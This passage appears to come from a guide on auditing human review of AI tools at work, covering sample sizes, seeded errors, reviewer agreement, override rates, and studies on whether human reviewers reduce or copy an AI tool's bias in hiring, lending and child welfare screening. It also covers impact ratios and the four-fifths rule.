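Suppose a share *p* of all items has a fault, and the auditor draws *n* items at random. Each item has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore:

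1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 2% of items have faults, the auditor needs to check 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. The table also shows what she could expect from checking 30, a tempting sample size because she can read that many items in a day or two.

| True fault rate | Chance of seeing a fault in 30 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
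| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

A sample of 30 letters is enough to show that advisers routinely ignore a rule, but it will usually miss a fault that affects one letter in a hundred. Splitting a sample of 150 into four quarterly samples of about 37 also makes rare faults easier to miss. The auditor finds new problems sooner, but each quarter she has only about a 53% chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of letters.

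The same formula shows what an auditor can conclude from finding no faults. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no faults only about 5% of the time. An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a sample of *n* items, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. It applies only to items that someone has examined, so it doesn't cover the VA's 180,000 reports with no mention of AI.

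The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If she notices only 80% of them, a 2% fault rate looks like 1.6% to her, and she needs to check 186 items instead of 149.

An audit can find a fault without showing precisely how common it is. The auditor who found 9 faults in 150 letters would estimate a rate of 6%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 3% to 11%. If the next audit finds 6 faults in 150 letters, chance alone could easily explain the fall.

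The sample also has to cover all the staff. Suppose one of the twenty advisers writes all the faulty letters, and 40% of her letters are faulty. If each adviser writes the same number of letters, the overall fault rate is 2%. An auditor who saves time by sampling letters from only five randomly chosen advisers has a 75% chance of leaving out the adviser at fault, however many letters the auditor reads.

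An auditor can use a sample spread across all advisers to describe the service, but it contains only seven or eight letters from each adviser, which is far too few to grade anyone. An adviser with no faults in seven letters could still have a fault rate as high as 35%.

### Random samples and risk-based samples

In a random sample, every item has a known chance of selection, so the auditor can estimate the fault rate for all the work. In a risk-based sample, the auditor picks items that are more likely to contain faults or would do more harm if they did. This finds more problems per hour but makes the overall fault rate look worse than it is.

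Suppose 200 of the service's 2,000 letters concern rent arrears that could lead to eviction. Ten per cent of these letters have a fault, compared with 1% of the rest, so 38 letters are faulty in all, or 1.9%. A random sample of 150 would contain about 15 arrears letters and about three faulty letters in total. If the auditor picks 150 arrears letters instead, she will find about 15 faulty ones, and the service will learn much more about what goes wrong in them. But the 10% fault rate applies only to arrears letters, so she can't report it as the rate for all the service's letters.

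She can get both results by sampling each group at random and weighting each group's fault rate by the group's size. If she finds 10 faults in 100 arrears letters and 1 in 100 ordinary letters, the raw rate is 11 in 200, or 5.5%, but the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.9%. This is still a rough figure because she found only one fault among the ordinary letters.

Random selection only works from a complete list. If advisers themselves mark which letters involved AI, the auditor should also include some unmarked letters. Otherwise an adviser who secretly uses a public chatbot will never appear in the sample.

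### Seeded errors

An auditor can check a sample of finished letters for errors that the reviewers missed, though the auditor may miss some too. The sample does not show how many errors the reviewers caught. To measure that, the auditor can plant errors among the real items that reviewers check.

Airports have long used the method in security screening. Software adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener reports it. The screener then sees a message that the software added the item, so nobody has to search the passenger for it.

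The advice service could do the same by changing a deadline in a draft or replacing current guidance with an outdated version. Someone has to keep a list of the altered drafts, and the software should block each one from being sent until the auditor has restored the correct text, because sending a tenant the wrong deadline to test an adviser would be indefensible. Staff should know that the service plants errors, though not when or where.

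If reviewers catch 14 of 20 deliberately planted errors, their measured catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. That sample is too small for a manager to rank a team that caught 16 above one that caught 14. If reviewers catch 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

The auditor can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose the reviewers also caught 28 real errors. If they catch 70% of errors, there were about 40 in total and they missed 12. If the true catch rate is at one of the ends of the interval, they could have missed as few as about 5 or as many as about 30.

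This estimate holds only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A misspelt name is easier to plant and to catch than a missing exception. Seeding also makes errors more common than usual, which may make reviewers more attentive and raise the measured rate above what they would achieve without the test.

### When two auditors disagree

Before trusting the scores, the organisation should have two auditors score some of the same items without seeing each other's results. The percentage of items on which they agree can be misleadingly high when nearly everything passes.

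Suppose each auditor passes 90 of 100 letters and they agree on 90 of them. They both pass 85 and both fail 5, while each fails 5 that the other passes. If they had scored at random but kept the same pass rates, they would still have agreed on 82% of letters (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

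A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.44 is mediocre. Of the 15 letters that at least one auditor failed, the auditors agreed on only 5. For the other 10, whether the adviser passed depended on which auditor read the letter.

Low agreement is common even among careful people. When Nirujan and colleagues chose the studies for their review, two of them judged each candidate independently. Their kappa was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full texts. They attribute the low agreement to ambiguity in applying their criteria to borderline studies. Kappa also tends to be lower when one answer is rare, and they accepted only 29 of the 455 full texts, so 0.28 may somewhat overstate their disagreement. If two auditors each passed half of the letters, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

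Nirujan and colleagues settled their disagreements by discussion. Auditors should do the same, then rewrite the criterion that caused the disagreement and score a new batch. If auditors can't agree on what counts as a fault, it would be unfair to hold an adviser responsible for it.

Auditors can also use AI to sort records, under the same rules as other staff. VA OIG's team used Copilot Chat with standardised prompts to go through interviews and documents, then confirmed that the output was faithful to the source material. At GAO, the US Congress's audit office, a person must review any AI content that informs an audit, and the content must be based on verifiable sources.

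### Approval counts and override rates

Managers often prefer figures that the software records automatically, such as the number of approvals or the override rate. These are easy to collect, but they can be the same for an excellent reviewer and a very poor one.

With *e* as the tool's error rate, *d* as the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* as the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes, her override rate is:

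*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 outputs from a tool with a 5% error rate, and each overrides 49 of them. The first corrects 30 of the 50 errors but spoils 19 correct outputs, which leaves 39 errors. The second corrects only 5 errors and spoils 44 correct outputs, which leaves 89. Both have an override rate of 4.9%, although the first improved the work and the second made it much worse.

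A fall in the override rate is just as hard to interpret, as it was when radiologists began rejecting fewer of their tool's findings. To explain it, the auditor has to establish the right answer for a random sample of outputs, including those the reviewers accepted. She can then estimate the tool's error rate and see which overrides were sensible.

Approval counts are even less informative, because staff may be unable to finish a task without approving. The Auditor General of Ontario examined the procurement of AI tools that write up doctors' conversations with patients. In tests, 12 of the 20 approved suppliers' tools recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the tools didn't require them to confirm that they had. The auditors recommended making suppliers add a compulsory confirmation.

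A confirmation would remind doctors to check the note and record who confirmed it, but every completed note would have one, whether or not anyone had noticed the wrong drug. The time between opening a note and confirming it is a little more useful, since nobody can check a long note in three seconds. But a doctor may leave a note open while she takes a phone call, so the auditor should treat timings as a reason to look more closely.

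### Do audits change what staff do?

The best evidence comes from health care, where researchers have tested audit and feedback for decades. *Audit and feedback*, a systematic review by Ivers and colleagues that the health research organisation Cochrane updated in 2026, included 292 randomised studies. In these studies, someone measured how health professionals worked, usually in prescribing or ordering tests, and gave them the results.

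In the 177 studies that compared audit and feedback with no audit and feedback, the share of cases in which professionals followed the recommended practice rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median gain was only 2.7 points, and at least a quarter of the results showed no improvement, so some audits evidently worked very well and raised the average.

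If advisers check the sources for 60% of their 2,000 letters, a gain of 6.2 points would mean about 124 more letters with checked sources. The median gain would mean 54 more. Either gain is worthwhile if the audit costs little, but even with the larger one, advisers would send about 676 letters without checking the sources. An organisation that needs every source checked will have to build the check into the work, for example by making the tool show the supporting passage before anyone can send the letter.

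These results are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect in offices than to its size. Advisers, like doctors, are busy professionals who may not know how far their habits depart from the standard. But physicians were the recipients in 81% of the studies, and the evidence ends in June 2020, before generative AI tools became common at work. Many of the audits also came with training or reminders, which can add to the effect. Prescribing leaves a clear record that researchers can compare with a guideline, whereas an auditor may struggle to tell whether an adviser read a source. The gains could still be larger in an office, because audits had more effect where performance started low, and people in the chatbot experiments rarely opened citations.

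In Cochrane's review, feedback had larger effects when it gave people results about their own work, a comparison with top performers or a benchmark, and a specific plan for improvement. Effects were also larger when the feedback involved a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew. Comparing people with the average of all their peers made no significant difference. These patterns come mostly from comparisons between trials, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

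Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. This may be because researchers chose to repeat it where habits were hardest to change. An organisation should still repeat the audit, because it has no other way to measure whether a correction worked, but it shouldn't expect the same message to become more effective with repetition.

The advice on individual feedback is hard to follow in small audits, because seven letters are too few to give an adviser a reliable score. But they are enough for a useful conversation. A senior adviser could go through two of the letters with her, show her the passage that a better check would have found, and agree on one thing to do differently before the next audit.

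## Does human review prevent unfair decisions?

A senior adviser who reviews two letters with a colleague may find that nobody opened one of the sources. She is much less likely to notice that the service treats one group of tenants worse than another, because each letter can look reasonable by itself. Yet law and policy often rely on individual reviewers to stop AI tools from discriminating.

### The claim, and what to compare it with

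The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The EU AI Act requires human oversight to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition of effective oversight also mentions fairness.

*Better Together*, a legal article on the AI Act, identifies three arguments for human oversight. A person can correct a tool's bias and errors, can answer for the decision in a way that software can't, and can take individual circumstances into account. The article concludes that the Act only partly puts these ideas into practice. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that oversight could make things worse for the people affected unless somebody keeps assessing whether it works.

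Researchers can test whether reviewers correct bias, but the answer depends on the comparison. Take an invented hiring tool that recommends 60% of men and 40% of women, and a recruiter who would pick 50% of each without it. If she follows the tool in half of all cases and decides for herself in the rest, she will pick 55% of men and 45% of women. She has halved the tool's 20-point gap, but the company had no gap at all before it bought the tool. In general:

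gap after review = *w* × tool's gap + (1 − *w*) × reviewer's own gap

Here *w* is the share of cases in which the reviewer follows the tool. The formula assumes that she follows it equally often whoever it favours. If she instead accepts every man the tool recommends but only half of the women it recommends, she will pick 60% of men and 20% of women, a wider gap than the tool's.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

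*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with people who hire or lend for a living. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received an invented loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

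The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so a user of the generic AI might see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they didn't. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved,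 or how much that applicant had paid back.

They hardly followed either AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

Bankers lost money by ignoring the advice. With the generic AI, the applicants they chose repaid an average of 110 points, compared with 120 for those the AI recommended. The researchers didn't test their models on a separate set of applicants, so the AI's advantage would probably be smaller with new applicants.

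Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans, so the gender gap that the fair AI removed was a gap against men. This is easy to miss if a summary says only that the fair AI "reduced gender bias". The generic AI strongly favoured men and pushed choices towards them. The conference paper describes the result as discrimination against women, but the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), shows that the generic AI clearly reversed the gap among male professionals and had a weaker effect on female ones.

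The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had not disfavoured Italians when they decided alone. The fair AI ignored nationality, but it did not remove the nationality gap because German professionals kept favouring Germans.

Before the task, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those who preferred women chose more women, those who preferred Italians chose more Italians, and neither AI made these tendencies consistently stronger or weaker. This is some reassurance for people who worry that an unbiased AI helps prejudiced reviewers discriminate more precisely by giving them a neutral baseline. But removing gender and nationality from the AI did not stop reviewers from acting on their own preferences.

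The professionals didn't rate the fair AI as any fairer than the generic one, despite what the researchers had told them. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than the others. An organisation therefore can't learn much about how much its staff rely on a tool by asking them.

### What the professionals said about fairness

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they generally put the employer first. One banker asked whether he should take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. Most didn't know whether their employer had any organised way of preventing discrimination.

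A sample of thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but the views suggest why a reviewer with full authority to override a biased tool might still accept its recommendation. She may think the bias is good for business or that her manager wants it. She would then lack the right intentions, which are one of the requirements for effective oversight.

The participants also thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases, especially "soft" qualities such as interview performance. Their results don't support that confidence, since the applicants they chose without AI did no better than a random selection would have. However, the participants had never met the applicants and had only a table of six characteristics to go on. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

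### When people copied the AI's bias

In an experiment at the University of Washington, people followed AI advice very closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who screened CVs for 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as construction manager and nurse practitioner) and eight poorly paid (such as housekeeper and usher).

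For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. All four were men with similarly good qualifications. Their names and memberships of student or heritage associations indicated their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which let the researchers check whether participants were paying attention. A green tick or red cross showed whether the AI recommended each candidate.

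The researchers simulated the AI, so they could set its bias. For moderate bias, they measured how often three real language models favoured white candidates when ranking similar CVs, then used those rates or reversed them. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to take two of one race and one of the other. The table shows how often the majority was white.

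| The AI's advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severely favours the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

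When the bias was moderate, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. When it was severe, they resisted slightly but still mostly followed the AI. Three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased advice and neutral or no advice were not statistically significant, though all eight differences were in the expected direction. Even participants who considered the advice poor chose far fewer white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

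Participants also took an implicit association test, either before or after the screening. In this test, people sort faces or names together with words such as "competent" as fast as they can, and their speed indicates which ones they associate. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. People who took the test before the screening were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, such as Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs.

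That figure describes a trend. The order of the tasks and the status of the job had a significant joint effect on people's choices, but no comparison between two groups was significant. The effect also involved the job's status, not the AI's bias, so it doesn't show that taking the test helps people resist a biased tool. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices. If the test helped at all, it may have done so just by reminding people that stereotypes exist.

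### Why the results differ

The AI moved choices by about 5 percentage points from chance in the European experiment, and by 24 to 41 points for high-status jobs in the American one. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. In the American experiment, the four serious candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose between them. The European professionals compared people who visibly differed in education, income and interview score, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the AI.

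The difference in incentives is harder to interpret. The European professionals earned more if they chose well, and they would have chosen better by following the AI. But they got no feedback between choices, so they couldn't discover this. With money at stake, they may have preferred to trust themselves. The American participants received $8.65 however well they chose, so they had little reason to question a recommendation. In 15% of the screening trials, participants picked the unqualified candidate, which suggests hurried reading. Wilson, Sim and colleagues excluded those trials from their analysis.

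The European researchers described each AI's approach to discrimination and displayed the generic AI's grades for gender and nationality on the screen. The American researchers never mentioned bias, and said they wanted to know whether AI tools decide as people do and make hiring more efficient. To detect the bias, a participant had to notice a racial pattern in a few ticks and crosses within four minutes. However, the European researchers' warning can't fully explain why the professionals in their study discounted the generic AI, because they discounted the fair one just as much.

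All of this is inference, because neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time. The participants also differed, since the Europeans were hiring and banking professionals and the Americans came from a general online panel.

Neither experiment can show how often staff follow a biased tool at work. Nobody won or lost a real job or mortgage, and participants made only 12 choices in one experiment and four in the other. A recruiter who uses the same tool for a year sees some of the people she recommended succeed or fail, talks to colleagues, and may have to explain a rejection to a manager or a court. This experience could make her more careful, or she could get used to accepting the tool's suggestions, as the radiologists with the blood-clot tool may have done.

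### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

A study of real recruiting gives a more favourable picture of human review. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI tool suggested 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions before searching the database themselves, or skip them and only search.

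The researchers calculated an impact ratio by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted just the AI's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the suggestions and 0.85 for those who looked at them first. With equal numbers of men and women available, that is 70, 81 and 85 women contacted for every 100 men.

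Recruiters who looked at the suggestions improved the balance in two stages. The ratio was 0.79 among the candidates they contacted from the AI's list and 0.88 among those they then found by searching, which was higher than for recruiters who had skipped the list. The ratio also rose as they examined candidates more closely, from 0.73 for candidates whose summaries they saw to 0.78 for those they clicked on and 0.85 for those they contacted.

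It isn't clear how the recruiters did this. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from them, so they probably couldn't have counted the women on their lists. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously, and that closer scrutiny leads to fairer choices. They also suspect that the AI learned its bias from decisions recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs.

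The study wasn't randomised. Recruiters decided when to look at the suggestions, partly according to how difficult the vacancy seemed and its industry. If they looked more often for jobs in which women are easier to find, the combination of recruiter and suggestions would appear fairer than it is. The paper also gives the difference between recruiters with and without the suggestions as 0.063, but the two averages, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. The larger figure matches the comparison for candidates found by searching.

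The main ratios compare women and men across the whole database, not just those qualified for each vacancy. Fewer electricians are women, so a fair search for an electrician would contact more men. But the ratio was only 0.59 even within the electricians' category, so the shortage of female electricians can't fully explain the gap. Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result, although the study does report bias in the company's own tool.

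### Child welfare screening

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score for each child, but in most of these cases they can disagree with it. Researchers who studied their decisions had to redo the analysis after the county sent corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the new results.

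If the county had investigated exactly the children the tool rated high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool actually investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Part of the wider gap under the tool alone comes from investigating more children of both races. But Black children would also have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% more likely under the workers' decisions.

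The workers therefore prevented most of the disparity that the tool alone would have produced. However, the gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, so the families saw little change.

A smaller gap is an improvement only if the workers still investigated the right children. In the original analysis, the tool alone seemed more accurate than the workers. In the corrected data, it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a clear conclusion about which is better. Accuracy is hard to measure here because the tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, and an investigation can affect that outcome.

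A randomised trial in another US county provides stronger evidence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of child welfare workers access to a similar risk score for some reported families but not for others (N = 4,681). Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, without increasing the overall number of investigations. When workers had the score, they also investigated significantly fewer of the Black children rated low-risk.

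Grimon and Mills couldn't let the tool decide alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They concluded that workers with the tool were probably both more effective and fairer than the tool alone would have been. The workers seem to have protected Hispanic and low-income children from excessive investigation that the tool alone would have caused. The tool reduced the workers' excessive investigation of low-risk Black children, but this result needs caution because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

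### Do reviewers reduce bias or add it?

If reviewers follow a tool in a fixed share of cases, the gap in outcomes between groups should fall between the tool's gap and the one reviewers would produce without it. In two of the field studies, people using the tool produced a slightly smaller gap than either the tool or people working alone.

| Setting and measure | Tool alone | People without the tool | People with the tool |
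|---|---|---|---|
| Jobindex: women contacted per 100 men | 70 | 81 | 85 |
| Allegheny County: Black–white gap in investigations | 17.9 points | 7.8 points | 7.1 points |

This could mean that the reviewers recognised which recommendations to reject. It could also be because recruiters chose when to use the Jobindex tool and the Allegheny comparison covers different years. The 0.7-point difference in Allegheny is too small to attribute to the tool. Both studies make it fairly clear that a biased tool would have done more harm without people reviewing its output.

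Reviewers can also add bias to a tool that has none. Suppose a lending tool refuses 40 of 100 applicants in each of two groups. If a loan officer overturns 10 refusals in one group and 4 in the other, the approval rates become 70% and 64%. She may have had good reasons in all 14 cases, or she may find it easier to sympathise with people like herself. Grimon and Mills cite earlier research that found questionable overrides when people kept the final say. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an earlier study of the Allegheny tool, found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would add to past injustice.

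The child welfare workers probably got good results partly because they had information the tool lacked. They knew the caller's current concern, while the tool in the randomised trial relied on past records. They also discussed each family in a team of about five, and the tool improved fairness more in larger teams. The American CV screeners had no such advantage, since they worked alone and under time pressure, with candidates chosen to be equally good.

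A hiring manager who has interviewed a candidate knows something that a CV-ranking tool doesn't, but may mistake a preference for similar people for insight into the candidate. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of results, and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. The full report also recommends that users justify their overrides. This helps only if the reasons are specific enough for somebody else to check. "Not a good fit" could hide almost any prejudice, but a colleague can check "has never managed a budget, which the job requires" against the CV and the job description.

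## How can an audit show whether staff use the tools fairly?

A colleague can judge a single override by comparing the recruiter's written reason with the CV. To learn whether recruiters override the tool more often against one group than another, somebody has to count the decisions for each group.

### Three places to look

Unfairness can come from the tool's output, from staff overriding that output, or from how staff choose which cases to use the tool on. An audit has to measure each separately, because a good result for one can hide a bad result for another.

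In an invented example, a company uses an AI tool to recommend job applicants for interview. Over a year, the tool assesses 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It recommends 56 from A (28%) and 27 from B (27%). Recruiters then remove 6 of the recommended applicants from A and add 10 others from that group. They remove 7 from B and add 1. The company therefore interviews 60 people from A (30%) and 21 from B (21%).

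The recruiters also choose which applications to put through the tool. Suppose the company received another 10 applications from A and 50 from B, and recruiters sorted these by hand.

| What the auditor compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that recruiters put through the tool | 200 of 210 (95%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |
| Applicants the tool recommended | 56 of 200 (28%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |
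| Recommended applicants whom recruiters removed | 6 of 56 (11%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| Other applicants whom recruiters added | 10 of 144 (7%) | 1 of 73 (1%) |
| Assessed applicants who got an interview | 60 of 200 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

The tool treated the two groups almost equally, and the gap in interviews comes from the overrides. If recruiters picked 3 of the 10 hand-sorted applicants from A and 6 of the 50 from B, the overall interview rates would be 30% for A and 18% for B, an even wider gap. An auditor who works only from the tool's log would miss those 60 people, so she also needs the full list of applications.

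### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio, the measure used in the Jobindex study, is a group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the highest rate of any group. It is 0.96 (27% / 28%) for the tool's recommendations and 0.70 (21% / 30%) for the interviews.

US employers usually compare this number with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, where a practice falls more heavily on one group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Under this rule, the company would pass an audit of its tool alone but fail an audit of its interviews.

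The ratio measures the size of a gap but takes no account of chance. A common test for that divides the difference between the two rates by the variation that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate, here 27%:

*z* = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.655

A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 10% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.10). Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when that figure is below 5%, so the company fails the four-fifths rule even though its gap isn't statistically significant. The reverse can happen at a very large employer. If it interviews 30% of 20,000 applicants from one group and 28.5% of 20,000 from another, the impact ratio is 0.95, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold, but *z* is about 3.3, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

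The auditor can also test the overrides alone. In group A, 10 of the 16 overrides helped the applicant, compared with 1 of 8 in group B. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers, gives a *p* of about 0.03. This is stronger evidence because it excludes the 276 cases in which recruiters followed the tool. But the test assumes the overrides are independent, which they aren't if one recruiter made most of them. The auditor should choose her tests before she sees the figures, because ten independent tests of a fair process have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

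The rule's official status in the United States is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. Former agency leaders dispute this and argue that the Supreme Court has long upheld liability for unequal effects, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers would still be liable for unequal effects without the guidelines, and in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026), experts say employers should keep testing for gaps. Auditors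 can still use the rule's arithmetic to do this, even if the rule is withdrawn.

### What small teams can conclude

In a small team, one decision can determine whether the ratio passes. If a team interviews 6 of 20 applicants from group A and 2 of 10 from group B, the ratio is 0.67. One more interview in group B would raise it to 1.00.

Even with the company's 300 applicants, the four-fifths rule often raises false alarms. If both groups had the same underlying 27% chance of an interview, one group's interview rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's in about one year in four.

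A small team can combine its figures from several periods, or add them to those of other teams that use the same tool for similar jobs. With the same interview rates and mix of groups, the company's gap would become statistically significant at about 420 applicants. But combining teams can hide a problem in one of them, so the auditor should also keep each team's overrides separate. A team with too few cases for useful statistics can still read every override. The company had only 24, which would probably take a day to read.

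### From a gap to an inquiry

A gap in outcomes between groups is a reason to look for a cause. Ogletree explains that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory of discrimination. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more. National Law Review's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence Systems for Bias in Employment Decision-Making* (2025) calls statistical signs of adverse impact "a warning light, not the finish line". The next steps it recommends include looking at how recruiters and managers actually use the output.

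At the invented company, the auditor pulls the files for all 24 overrides and asks someone who can't see the applicants' groups to judge the reasons. She might learn that the seven people removed from group B all lacked a compulsory licence, which the tool had failed to check. Then the recruiters were right, and the tool needs fixing. Or she might find that recruiters removed them for gaps in their employment history. She should then look for people in group A whom recruiters kept despite similar gaps. If there are several, the recruiters applied the standard to only one group.

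The additions need the same treatment but are harder to examine. Recruiters may have a good reason for each of the ten people they added from group A, such as relevant volunteer work that the tool ignored. But some of the 72 people from group B whom neither the tool nor the recruiters chose may have done similar volunteer work, and passing them over could be unfair. Nobody records a reason for leaving the tool's decision unchanged, so the auditor has to search those 72 files herself.

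A ratio close to 1 doesn't prove fairness either, because recruiters could remove the same share of both groups but remove the strongest candidates from only one.

### When fairness measures conflict

Fairness can mean equal selection rates or equal error rates across groups, and an organisation often can't achieve both. Equal error rates mean that qualified people have the same chance of being wrongly rejected whatever their group, and unqualified people have the same chance of being wrongly accepted.

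Suppose all 300 applicants took a work test, and recruiters chose whom to interview without seeing the results. The auditor compares the results with the recruiters' choices.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Interviewed, among those who passed | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Interviewed, among those who failed | 12 of 120 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
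| Interviewed overall | 60 of 200 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

The same decisions that failed the four-fifths rule now look fair, and even slightly favourable to group B. To equalise the interview rates, the company would have to interview nine more people from group B, but only seven of those it hadn't interviewed from that group passed the test. It would then interview every qualified person in group B and only 60% of those in group A.

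The conflict follows from how the rates combine. If *q* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people selected and *u* the share of unqualified people selected, then:

selection rate = *tq* + *u*(1 − *q*)

When *t* and *u* are each the same for both groups but *q* differs, the selection rates must also differ, unless *t* equals *u*, in which case the process doesn't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones.

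Checking for equal error rates requires a trustworthy measure of who is qualified. If the work test used software that mostly people in group A had used in earlier jobs, its results would favour them and make an unfair process look fair in the audit. Employers also usually learn how well people perform only after hiring them, so they don't know how well the people they rejected would have performed.

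For hiring, it is probably best to start with selection rates, which can be compared without knowing whether each decision was correct, and add error rates where there is a credible way to test that. For a tool that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, error rates should come first, because wrongful accusations matter more than the overall share of each group flagged. The organisation should write down its choice before the audit so that a manager can't pick whichever measure looks better afterwards.

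### The swap test for tools that write text

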